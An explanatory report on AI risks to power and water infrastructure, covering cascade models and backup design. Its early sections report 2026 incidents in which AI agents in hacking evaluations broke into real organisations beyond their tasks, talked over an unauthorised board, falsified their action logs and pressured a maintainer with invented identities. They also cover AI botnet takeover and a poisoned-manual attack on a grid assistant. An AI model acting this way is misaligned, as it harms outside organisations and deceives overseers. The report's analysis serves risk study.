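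The prediction could be hard to check even with a clear definition. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster expects the next great failure to come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In November, a forced installation that didn't involve AI grounded flights across the United States. If a similar mistake shuts down a grid that uses AI, investigators will have to work out whether it would have caused the blackout without the AI.

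## How AI agents and AI-assisted attackers could disrupt infrastructure

The failures described so far began with software or staff that had permission to change the equipment. AI could also disrupt equipment it has no permission to change, either because an agent goes beyond its task while pursuing a goal people gave it or because a person uses AI to attack. A human attacker may want a blackout but may also fear prison or retaliation. An agent would more likely cause a blackout as a side effect, and the threat of punishment could not deter it.

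### Agents that went beyond their tasks

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began with OpenAI's tests of how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, working alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

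The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to a research system at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's security staff did not connect all this to their own tests until 20 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face had died down.

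The agents had worked out the hidden data within hours, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never included that check, so nothing they found in the attack could have raised their scores.

A smaller event on 4 July, before the attack, may be more relevant to infrastructure. Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages. The outage didn't help any agent with its task. A utility's systems could fail in the same way if many agents kept sending them requests.

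After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models breached three organisations in total. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the breach.

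The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned that they were not, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Both companies were testing models on hacking, but an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government system in June was only researching medical spending. When it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It copied public and non-public data and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or deleted anything. Three other agencies may also be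 affected, but TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that nobody had confirmed this.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, using a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The agent's test file did no known harm, but for nearly two months neither the company nor the government knew that an intruder had been able to write to the server. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

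The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

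GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is far higher than the rate Anthropic found, but the two figures aren't comparable because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Most of the actions also belonged to one line of activity, in which later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left.

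### Loss of control or careless testing

Some researchers regard these incidents as early signs that humans are losing control of agents, while others blame the people who set up the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured environment (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face breach negligence.

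OpenAI's own account gives them considerable support. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and one of its teams saw some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together.

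Other details are harder to blame on the set-up. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code there until another agent approved this and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Engineers rely on such records to work out what caused a blackout. In AISI's tests, impossible tasks explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

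The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues examined and could redact their report, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspect that the disclosures were a publicity stunt, but this is unlikely for the largest incident because Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

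Even if Misra's explanation is entirely correct, it is bad news, because an agent rewarded in training for getting around obstacles may get around ones that matter, whether or not anyone would call it rogue. The practical disagreement is over whether better-run tests and tighter security would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who say that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, had failed as much as security had.

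A utility would normally buy a model with its safeguards switched on, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. If that is true, an accident of this kind would be much less likely. But three organisations that specialise in testing dangerous models each made serious mistakes in setting up their tests, and a water company is unlikely to be more careful. The company could also unknowingly give an agent an impossible task, such as cutting pumping costs by 10% at a plant that already runs as cheaply as it can.

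### Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet

In his September essay on pacing AI development, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months (March to September 2027). He meant a botnet, a network of AI bots linked by malware, and thought it could cause billions of dollars in damage, Gulf News reports.

Such a swarm would have to break into a huge variety of systems, stay coordinated, and keep running after its developer tried to stop it. The July agents managed the first two on a small scale. They did not show that they could keep operating without their developer, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and the attack wound down once many of their runs ended on 12 July.

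Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks an agent could escape this dependence by renting computing power elsewhere. "They can't unplug you," he says. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely soon because the most capable models need huge data centres, so very few places in the world could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems.

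Thickstun's objection applies more to copies of the model than to the machines it might hijack. A single model in one data centre could direct malware on millions of ordinary computers, but its owner could stop the attack by shutting the model down. The objection will also weaken if smaller models catch up. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

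An AI botnet could plausibly cause billions of dollars in damage by September 2027. A faulty update from one cybersecurity company did damage on that scale in 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world, with no AI or attacker involved. There is much less evidence that AI agents could take over the whole internet by then. They would have to defeat thousands of independently run networks and find somewhere to run that nobody could switch off.

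### People who attack with AI

An attacker needs only an agent that follows instructions well, not one that escapes. AISI measures this on "ranges", simulated networks on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

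A range called Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but got stuck in the office computing part, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones, the office range, in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the office range in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three successes to six on the office range. The longer trend is clearer. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the newest models were ahead of even that trend.

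These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching for it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Suppose that in a real network each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who would then shut the attacker out. Only about 19% of attacks would get through all the steps unnoticed (0.95 to the power of 32), so a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts on the range would succeed in about 6% on the real network. An attacker who could try 100 such networks would still expect to break into about six.

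AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks. In June, US Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's (NSA's) classified systems within hours during an authorised test. The NSA has issued no statement, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Without details of the test, Warner's claim is weak evidence that Mythos can break into defended systems in general.

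Attackers have already used AI against a utility. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes an investigation by the industrial security firm Dragos into an intruder who asked Claude to map a water utility's office network. Claude had not been told to look for industrial systems, but it identified a server used to monitor and control industrial processes and recommended it as a priority target. The intruder may not have known what the server was for, so AI supplied some expertise as well as speed, though controlling a pump would take much more than finding the server.

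An attacker could also exploit the utility's own AI. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an assistant helps grid operators by consulting manuals, maintenance records and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources without having to touch the controls. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, which strains neighbouring equipment, and other software reuses the same false information.

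Attacks on industrial equipment don't depend on AI. In 2026, officials warned about attacks on industrial controllers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that an attacker locked operators out of the central controller at a food plant and, in a separate case, wiped another controller's settings. The security firm Profero attributes the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state. In October, an attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets caused physical damage, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. If they didn't, AI helps people do something they can already do without it.

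### From a breached server to a blackout

None of the AI incidents cut off anyone's power or water. Someone who has broken into a utility's office server still faces several obstacles:

- Separate networks. Many utilities keep their control systems apart from email and billing, so the intruder has to find a second way in. This protection is weakening as companies connect the two to save money and collect data.
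- Physical protection devices. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software orders. A protective relay may leave people without power, but it saves equipment that could take months to replace. Some relays are digital, however, and an intruder who reaches them could change their settings.
- Local knowledge. The intruder has to know which valve matters and what the staff will do when it closes. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky describe many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", and Help Net Security argues that understanding the machinery separates the attackers who do serious damage from the rest.

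AI is most likely to erode the third obstacle. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an analysis from Georgetown University's research centre CSET that predates today's agents, concluded that machine learning would help advanced attackers fail less often on industrial systems but wouldn't make unsophisticated attackers better. That conclusion now looks too reassuring, because a general-purpose model can explain a control system to someone who has never seen one. It can't easily explain undocumented details, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather.

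An attacker who wants to black out a region has to choose the right breakers, but an agent that accidentally enters a control network can do damage without understanding the system. It might overload an old controller with requests or delete settings that seem to be in its way. Such accidents would probably be local, because an agent would hit several critical points at once only by chance.

### How AI changes the position of defenders

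The skills that help a model attack also help it find weaknesses that people can then repair. Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview discovered thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Under Project Glasswing, the company lets technology suppliers use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AI may also help after a break-in. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their AI system ranked in the top ten at a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than 1,000 teams. They examined its malware analysis and network tracing, which a utility would need to find out what an intruder had done.

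A fix only helps once the utility has installed it. If a power station can update its controllers only during a yearly shutdown, a flaw discovered a week after the shutdown will stay open for another 51 weeks, even if AI writes the fix in an hour. The supplier's announcement of the fix may also help attackers find the flaw.

Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, says that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. His company sells security services to such firms, and he gives no source for the figures. But he is probably right that few operators can afford to upgrade everything at once. He expects many suppliers to stop supporting older versions of their software, which would leave utilities with known flaws and no patches. Those utilities would then depend on firewalls,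 separate networks and tight limits on what each account can do.

AI is therefore likely to help large software companies defend themselves before it helps a small waterworks, where patching and building defences can take years, according to Gulf News. During that time, attackers will have better tools against equipment that has barely changed. Faster detection would reduce their advantage even where nobody can replace the equipment. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, but they had already been active for three days because its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran.

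## How a local failure spreads through connected systems

A tripped power line or a hacked controller can harm a whole society only if many other things depend on it. For decades, engineers have studied how one fault leads to others, mostly without AI in mind. AI adds new connections between systems and puts the same software in many places.

### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds. Emergency planners still use the scheme, for example in the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Understanding CI Dependencies and Interdependencies*. Most of these examples come from extracts of the 2001 article that Penn State World Campus reprints:

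- Physical dependence means that one system needs another's material output. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver its coal, and the railway may need the station's electricity.
- Cyber dependence means that a system needs information from elsewhere. A water treatment plant may rely on signals from a remote control room.
- Geographic dependence means that one local event can damage several systems. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, an explosion there cuts both, although neither needs the other to work.
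- Logical dependence covers everything else, and usually works through people's decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads, and the roads jam.

The 2001 article gives the 1998 failure of a single satellite, Galaxy 4, as an example of how a failure in one system spreads to others. Most American pagers stopped working, including many that hospitals used to call doctors.

AI mainly adds cyber dependence, and some of it is circular. If a grid operator balances supply and demand with a model in a commercial data centre, the grid and the data centre depend on each other. Data centres have diesel generators, so the circularity would matter most in a long blackout, or if the network equipment between the two lost power first.

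Logical dependence is easier to miss. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, say that analysts rarely include it in their assessments and tend to classify it as "human factors". Suppose an AI model causes a blackout in one country, and regulators in five others order their utilities to switch off the same model that afternoon. Those utilities lose their forecasts even though none of their own systems has failed, and no one could have predicted this from a map of cables and pipes.

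### Two networks that need each other

A well-known mathematical model shows why mutual dependence can be dangerous. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) describes a power network and a communication network with equal numbers of nodes. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer gets its electricity from the same station.

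A node works only if its partner in the other network works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. If some power stations are destroyed at random, their computers fail too, and the power network breaks into one large cluster and some fragments. The stations in the fragments stop working, and so do their computers. Losing those computers may split the communication network, which disables more power stations. This continues until no more nodes fail.

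Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and W the share still working at the end. For random networks, the equations simplify to:

one network alone: W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))

a coupled pair: W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. For the coupled pair, this chance is squared because each node needs such a link in both networks.

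A single network collapses when p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, drops below 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. The average node then has only one surviving neighbour, which is barely enough to hold a cluster together. The coupled pair collapses much earlier, when p drops below about 2.4554/k. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, which appears to be a typo.) With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it collapses, while the pair can lose only about 39%.

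The pair also collapses more suddenly. With 38% of the nodes removed, about 55% of a single network still works, compared with 37% of the pair. With 39% removed, the single network drops to 54% and the pair to zero. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also reports that isolated networks decline gradually while coupled ones collapse abruptly. An operator who monitored only the share of a coupled system still working would get little warning of a collapse.

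In this model, coupled networks with a few very well-connected hubs are more fragile than coupled networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. A single network with hubs withstands random damage well because the damage usually misses the hubs. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes how this pattern may have occurred in Italy's 2003 blackout. Communication switches lost power and failed, and substations that relied on them then lost their control signals. But the paper also notes that real power and communication networks aren't random.

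### Why coupling can also help

In the 2009 model, the only useful thing communication does is keep power stations running. In a real grid, it lets control-centre operators see which lines are overloaded and act before those lines fail. Overloads also spread differently from the failures in the model. When a line breaks, its current shifts to every parallel path, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away.

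In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) put both features into simulations using a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many of the others had a communication link. More links made the grid sturdier, whether the communication equipment had reliable batteries or some of it failed when its area lost power. The links did harm only in an extreme design, in which generators stopped the moment they lost communication. Korkali and colleagues consider that design unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent it.

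AI could make it more plausible that a local failure spreads through connected systems. If a power station can fall back on local settings when its AI controller goes offline, the benefits of better coordination may well outweigh the extra ways to fail. But a station that has lost both its manual mode and the staff who knew how to use it shuts down when its controller goes offline.

In other simulations, too, most cascades stop early. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* (Hoff, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) ran 120,000 simulations of transmission line outages on artificial power and water networks for Phoenix, Arizona. In 89% of them, no substation or water system failed. About 3.7% ended in large failures of both power and water, roughly a third of the cases in which failures spread beyond the lines. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing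 for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (Graham, Webster and colleagues, 2026) simulated the loss of 37 of 107 substations in a standard test grid. The damage spread into the communication network, but the system settled at about 60% of normal operation instead of collapsing.

Buldyrev and colleagues' model is therefore good evidence that sudden collapse is possible in principle, but its 39% figure isn't a forecast for any real grid. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) likewise warns that models based only on how components are connected can mislead, because failures also depend on how people and equipment operate.

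### Many failures from one cause

Systems can also fail together from a shared cause, without affecting each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it undermines the usual defence of adding backups.

Suppose a hospital has ten generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But if one failure in ten comes from a flaw that all the generators share, such as contaminated fuel, the chance that all ten fail is about one in 1,000.

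| Number of generators | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | one in 100 billion billion | 0.1% |

After the second generator, more backups barely help. The hospital would do better to test its fuel or buy a different kind of generator.

The nuclear industry has collected data on common-cause failures for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* counts an event as one if two or more components fail close together in time because of a single cause and a single "coupling mechanism", the feature that exposes them all to that cause. Components that would have failed if needed also count, so backups can have a common-cause failure while the plant runs normally. The coupling may come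 from shared design, manufacturing quality, maintenance, operation or environment.

Two utilities that use the same AI model share a design, so they can have the same flaws. If the model updates automatically, they also share maintenance, and a faulty update can introduce the same error at both utilities at once.

In a hypothetical region, 20 grid operators each get their demand forecast badly wrong on 1% of days. The region can cope if up to four of them do so on the same day. If their errors are independent, five or more operators will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If a tenth of each operator's errors come from a flaw in a model that all 20 use, all 20 will be wrong together about once every three years. Each operator's error rate is 1% in both cases, so none of them could discover the danger from its own records.

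Regulators could discover a shared dependency by asking which operators use which model, but the answer may be hard to get. Thapa and colleagues describe an AI system's supply chain as everything needed to build and run it, including training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. Two utilities with different vendors may therefore depend on the same underlying model or cloud. Staff may also use public chatbots for troubleshooting without telling anyone, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI".

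Sharing a model also has advantages. People find flaws sooner in a model with thousands of users than in one with ten, and the developer can then fix them for everyone. The 20 grid operators would still need reserves for a day when they were all wrong at once.

### Agents that react to each other

AI agents could also destabilise a system when each of them works as intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this in a thought experiment about a smart grid, which uses digital communication to adjust electricity supply and demand. In one variant, trading agents copy each other and make prices volatile, or they keep prices high without agreeing to. In another, agents of different kinds produce chaotic price movements.

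Suppose a grid is 100 MW short of power. An agent that controls a large set of batteries measures the shortfall every minute and supplies a quarter of it. The shortfall drops to 75 MW, then to 56 MW, and soon almost disappears. If ten such agents act on the same grid, they together supply 250 MW and turn the shortfall into a surplus of 150 MW. A minute later they withdraw 375 MW, which leaves the grid 225 MW short.

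If n agents each correct a fraction a of the error, the error in the next round is 1 − na times the current one. When na exceeds 2, the error changes sign and grows each round. If each agent corrects a quarter of the error, adding a ninth agent makes the grid unstable. Testing any one agent alone would not reveal the problem.

Grid engineers have long known how to avoid this by giving each generator a fixed share of the response, so that the total is the right size. Batteries also run out of capacity, which limits the swings. The risk is greatest where competing companies install agents faster than the grid operator can set rules for them, or where the agents learn new responses after the operator has approved them.

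### Three large outages

AI did not cause any of the following three outages, but they show how far failures can spread through existing infrastructure and how long repairs can take.

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility hadn't cut back. The utility's alarm software had stopped working, so the control room staff didn't realise they were losing lines. For about an hour the lines failed one at a time, and each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The final cascade took about seven minutes. It cut power to more than 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Learning by Candlelight*. Hackaday's *The 2003 Northeast Blackout and the Harsh Lessons of Grid Failures* (2023) puts the longest wait for power at three days, while the official US-Canadian investigation put it at four.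 Estimates of the deaths range from dozens to about 100.

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file made the program look for a 21st value where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 97% of the affected systems were back online after six days. Falcon uses machine learning to detect attacks, but an ordinary programming error caused the crashes.

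On 28 April 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more stations disconnected. Within seconds almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, an area with well over 50 million people. Portugal restored its grid around midnight, and Spain's transmission network was running again after about 16 hours.

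The CrowdStrike outage is the best guide to what a flaw in a widely used AI model might do. The computers failed together because they had received the same file, not because one infected or overloaded another, so separate power supplies or networks would not have helped. The two blackouts, by contrast, spread from one piece of equipment to the next, and people could have stopped them along the way. All three failures disrupted societies that otherwise still worked, where the equipment was undamaged and crews could reach it. People trying to restore service after a much larger failure could not count on either condition.

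### Perrow's argument that accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. If a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

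Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent, so blaming the last person who touched it overlooks the cause. He also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each device adds interactions of its own. Organising people to run these systems safely is also hard, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires strict central instructions that everyone follows immediately.

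Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions. AI's opacity could make those interactions more complex, and automation without human checks could tighten the coupling further. On this view, a grid run by AI belongs in a more dangerous category than the one Perrow put grids in.

His critics point to organisations that run complex, dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Clark-Ginsberg, DeSmet and colleagues (2021), in *Disaster Risk Creation and Cascading Disasters Within Large Technological Systems*, accept that power grids and water systems can be this reliable with the right organisation and incentives. But they think organisations more commonly create risk, and they quote another sociologist, Todd La Porte, who called high reliability "unlikely, demanding and at risk". The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's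 Electricity System* (2017) finds it impressive that there have been so few large, long outages, given how many things can go wrong.

The accident record can't settle the dispute, because Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen. An engineer would call a grid that fails badly once in 20 years a success, and Perrow would still call that failure "normal". His theory is more useful as advice about design. Even if operators can't foresee every combination of faults, they can loosen the coupling so that an unexpected failure stays small.

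### What stops a cascade

Grid operators deliberately loosen the coupling. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls across the grid. In automatic load shedding, relays in local substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it drops below set levels. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no forecast, central computer or communication link, so an AI model's error elsewhere can't prevent it unless someone has given the model control of the relays.

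Operators can also shed load by hand. Early on 15 February 2021, a winter storm in Texas pushed demand above supply, and the operator imposed rolling blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing, as Bridger recounts for the UN's disaster risk office. The blackouts prevented a collapse but left millions of people without heating, many for days, and the state attributed more than 200 deaths to the storm.

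Load shedding, or disconnecting customers, doesn't stop every kind of cascade. In the Iberian blackout the main problem was high voltage, which load shedding can make worse. The automatic systems operated but could not prevent the blackout. An AI controller might likewise cause a kind of failure that existing protection wasn't built to stop.

Another defence is to split the grid into islands, each of which balances its own supply and demand. An island with 800 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of demand has to disconnect 200 MW of demand, but it can keep supplying the other 800 MW even if neighbouring islands fail. In 2003, most of New England separated from the collapsing area and kept its power. However, a region that cuts itself off can't import electricity when its own power stations fail.

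Backup power can similarly stop a failure from spreading between sectors. A phone mast with an eight-hour battery keeps working through a six-hour blackout. Korkali and colleagues recommend reliable backup power for critical components, and also mention batteries for traffic signals on important roads.

These measures don't help much against failures with a common cause, which call for a diversity of systems. During the July 2024 outage, computers with other security software kept running. UT Austin News' *Diversify To Avoid a Repeat of Blackouts, Study Suggests* (2019) describes research that attributes blackouts in California to several power units failing at once from the same root cause, and that recommends a wider mix of fuels. With AI, neighbouring utilities could use different models, or each could check its main model against a simple forecasting formula.

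However, systems that appear diverse may still share weaknesses. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission cautions its analysts that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design, and two AI products can likewise be built on the same underlying model. Models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes, even if their developers work independently. The simple formula may therefore be a better check than a second advanced model, even though it is less accurate under ordinary conditions.

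Operators can also install updates in stages. If a utility group installs a new model at 1% of its 1,000 sites and waits a week before updating the rest, a flaw that appears immediately will affect only ten sites. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage. The delay won't catch a flaw that appears only in a rare heatwave, and if the update fixes a security hole, the other sites stay exposed for longer.

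## When an infrastructure collapse would become permanent

Engineers ended the outages of 2003, 2024 and 2025 within days or weeks. An infrastructure failure would be existential only if it caused extinction or a collapse from which the survivors could never recover. Anyone who argues that this could happen has to explain why repairs would fail and why no one could ever rebuild afterward.

### Three layers of defence

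*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence against human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, because people live all over the planet, some in isolation or with several years' food, and a few survivors might rebuild.

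A risk has to get past all three layers, so its probability of causing extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider collapses in which society loses some vital capability and humanity slowly dies out as a result, perhaps over thousands of years. For infrastructure, it is simpler to define e as the probability that humanity never recovers from the global catastrophe, whether or not humans go extinct.

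Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI-caused infrastructure failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 20% and g is 5%. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 1%, and the existential risk depends on e:

| Invented chance that the global catastrophe is permanent (e) | Resulting existential risk (p) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

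Two people who agree about AI and power grids could therefore disagree 5,000-fold about the existential risk. Uncertainty about e also matters, because even a small chance that e is high can greatly raise the estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that e is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, should use the average of about 2.1%, nearly all of which comes from the value they consider unlikely.

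Past blackouts can't settle the value of e, because none of them was global. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, especially with AI, where analysts may not have imagined some of the relevant disasters. It proposes that one group should write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters should then estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

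The product also helps planners decide where to spend money. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which one they can halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. If a faulty AI update shut down grids all over the world within minutes, g would be close to 100%, and a plan to contain the failure would achieve little. Testing the update beforehand or storing food would do more. With a large budget, it is usually best to strengthen all three layers, because each becomes harder to improve as the cheap measures run out.

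An infrastructure failure can also make it harder to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list three properties that make a spreading disaster harder to stop: it hinders cooperation, people don't recognise it as a danger, or it moves too fast. An AI failure on the grid could have all three if it cut off phone service, began as a slow drift in forecasts and then spread in seconds. One precaution they suggest is not storing the plans for a power cut on computers.

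Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to catastrophe into more steps. An AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows. The catastrophe becomes existential if preservation and recovery also fail. They list alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery as barriers that could fail along the way. A disaster need not involve all of these failing in sequence. For example, if someone attacks a grid with an AI model that works exactly as intended, technical alignment need not have failed.

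The October 2026 preprint is a conceptual analysis and does not estimate how likely any barrier is to fail. Its most useful advice is that each step needs its own evidence. For infrastructure, the evidence is good for the early steps and poor for the final ones. AI agents have broken into servers, and ordinary faults have blacked out whole countries, but no modern society has lost its electricity permanently.

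### How much damage a very large blackout would do

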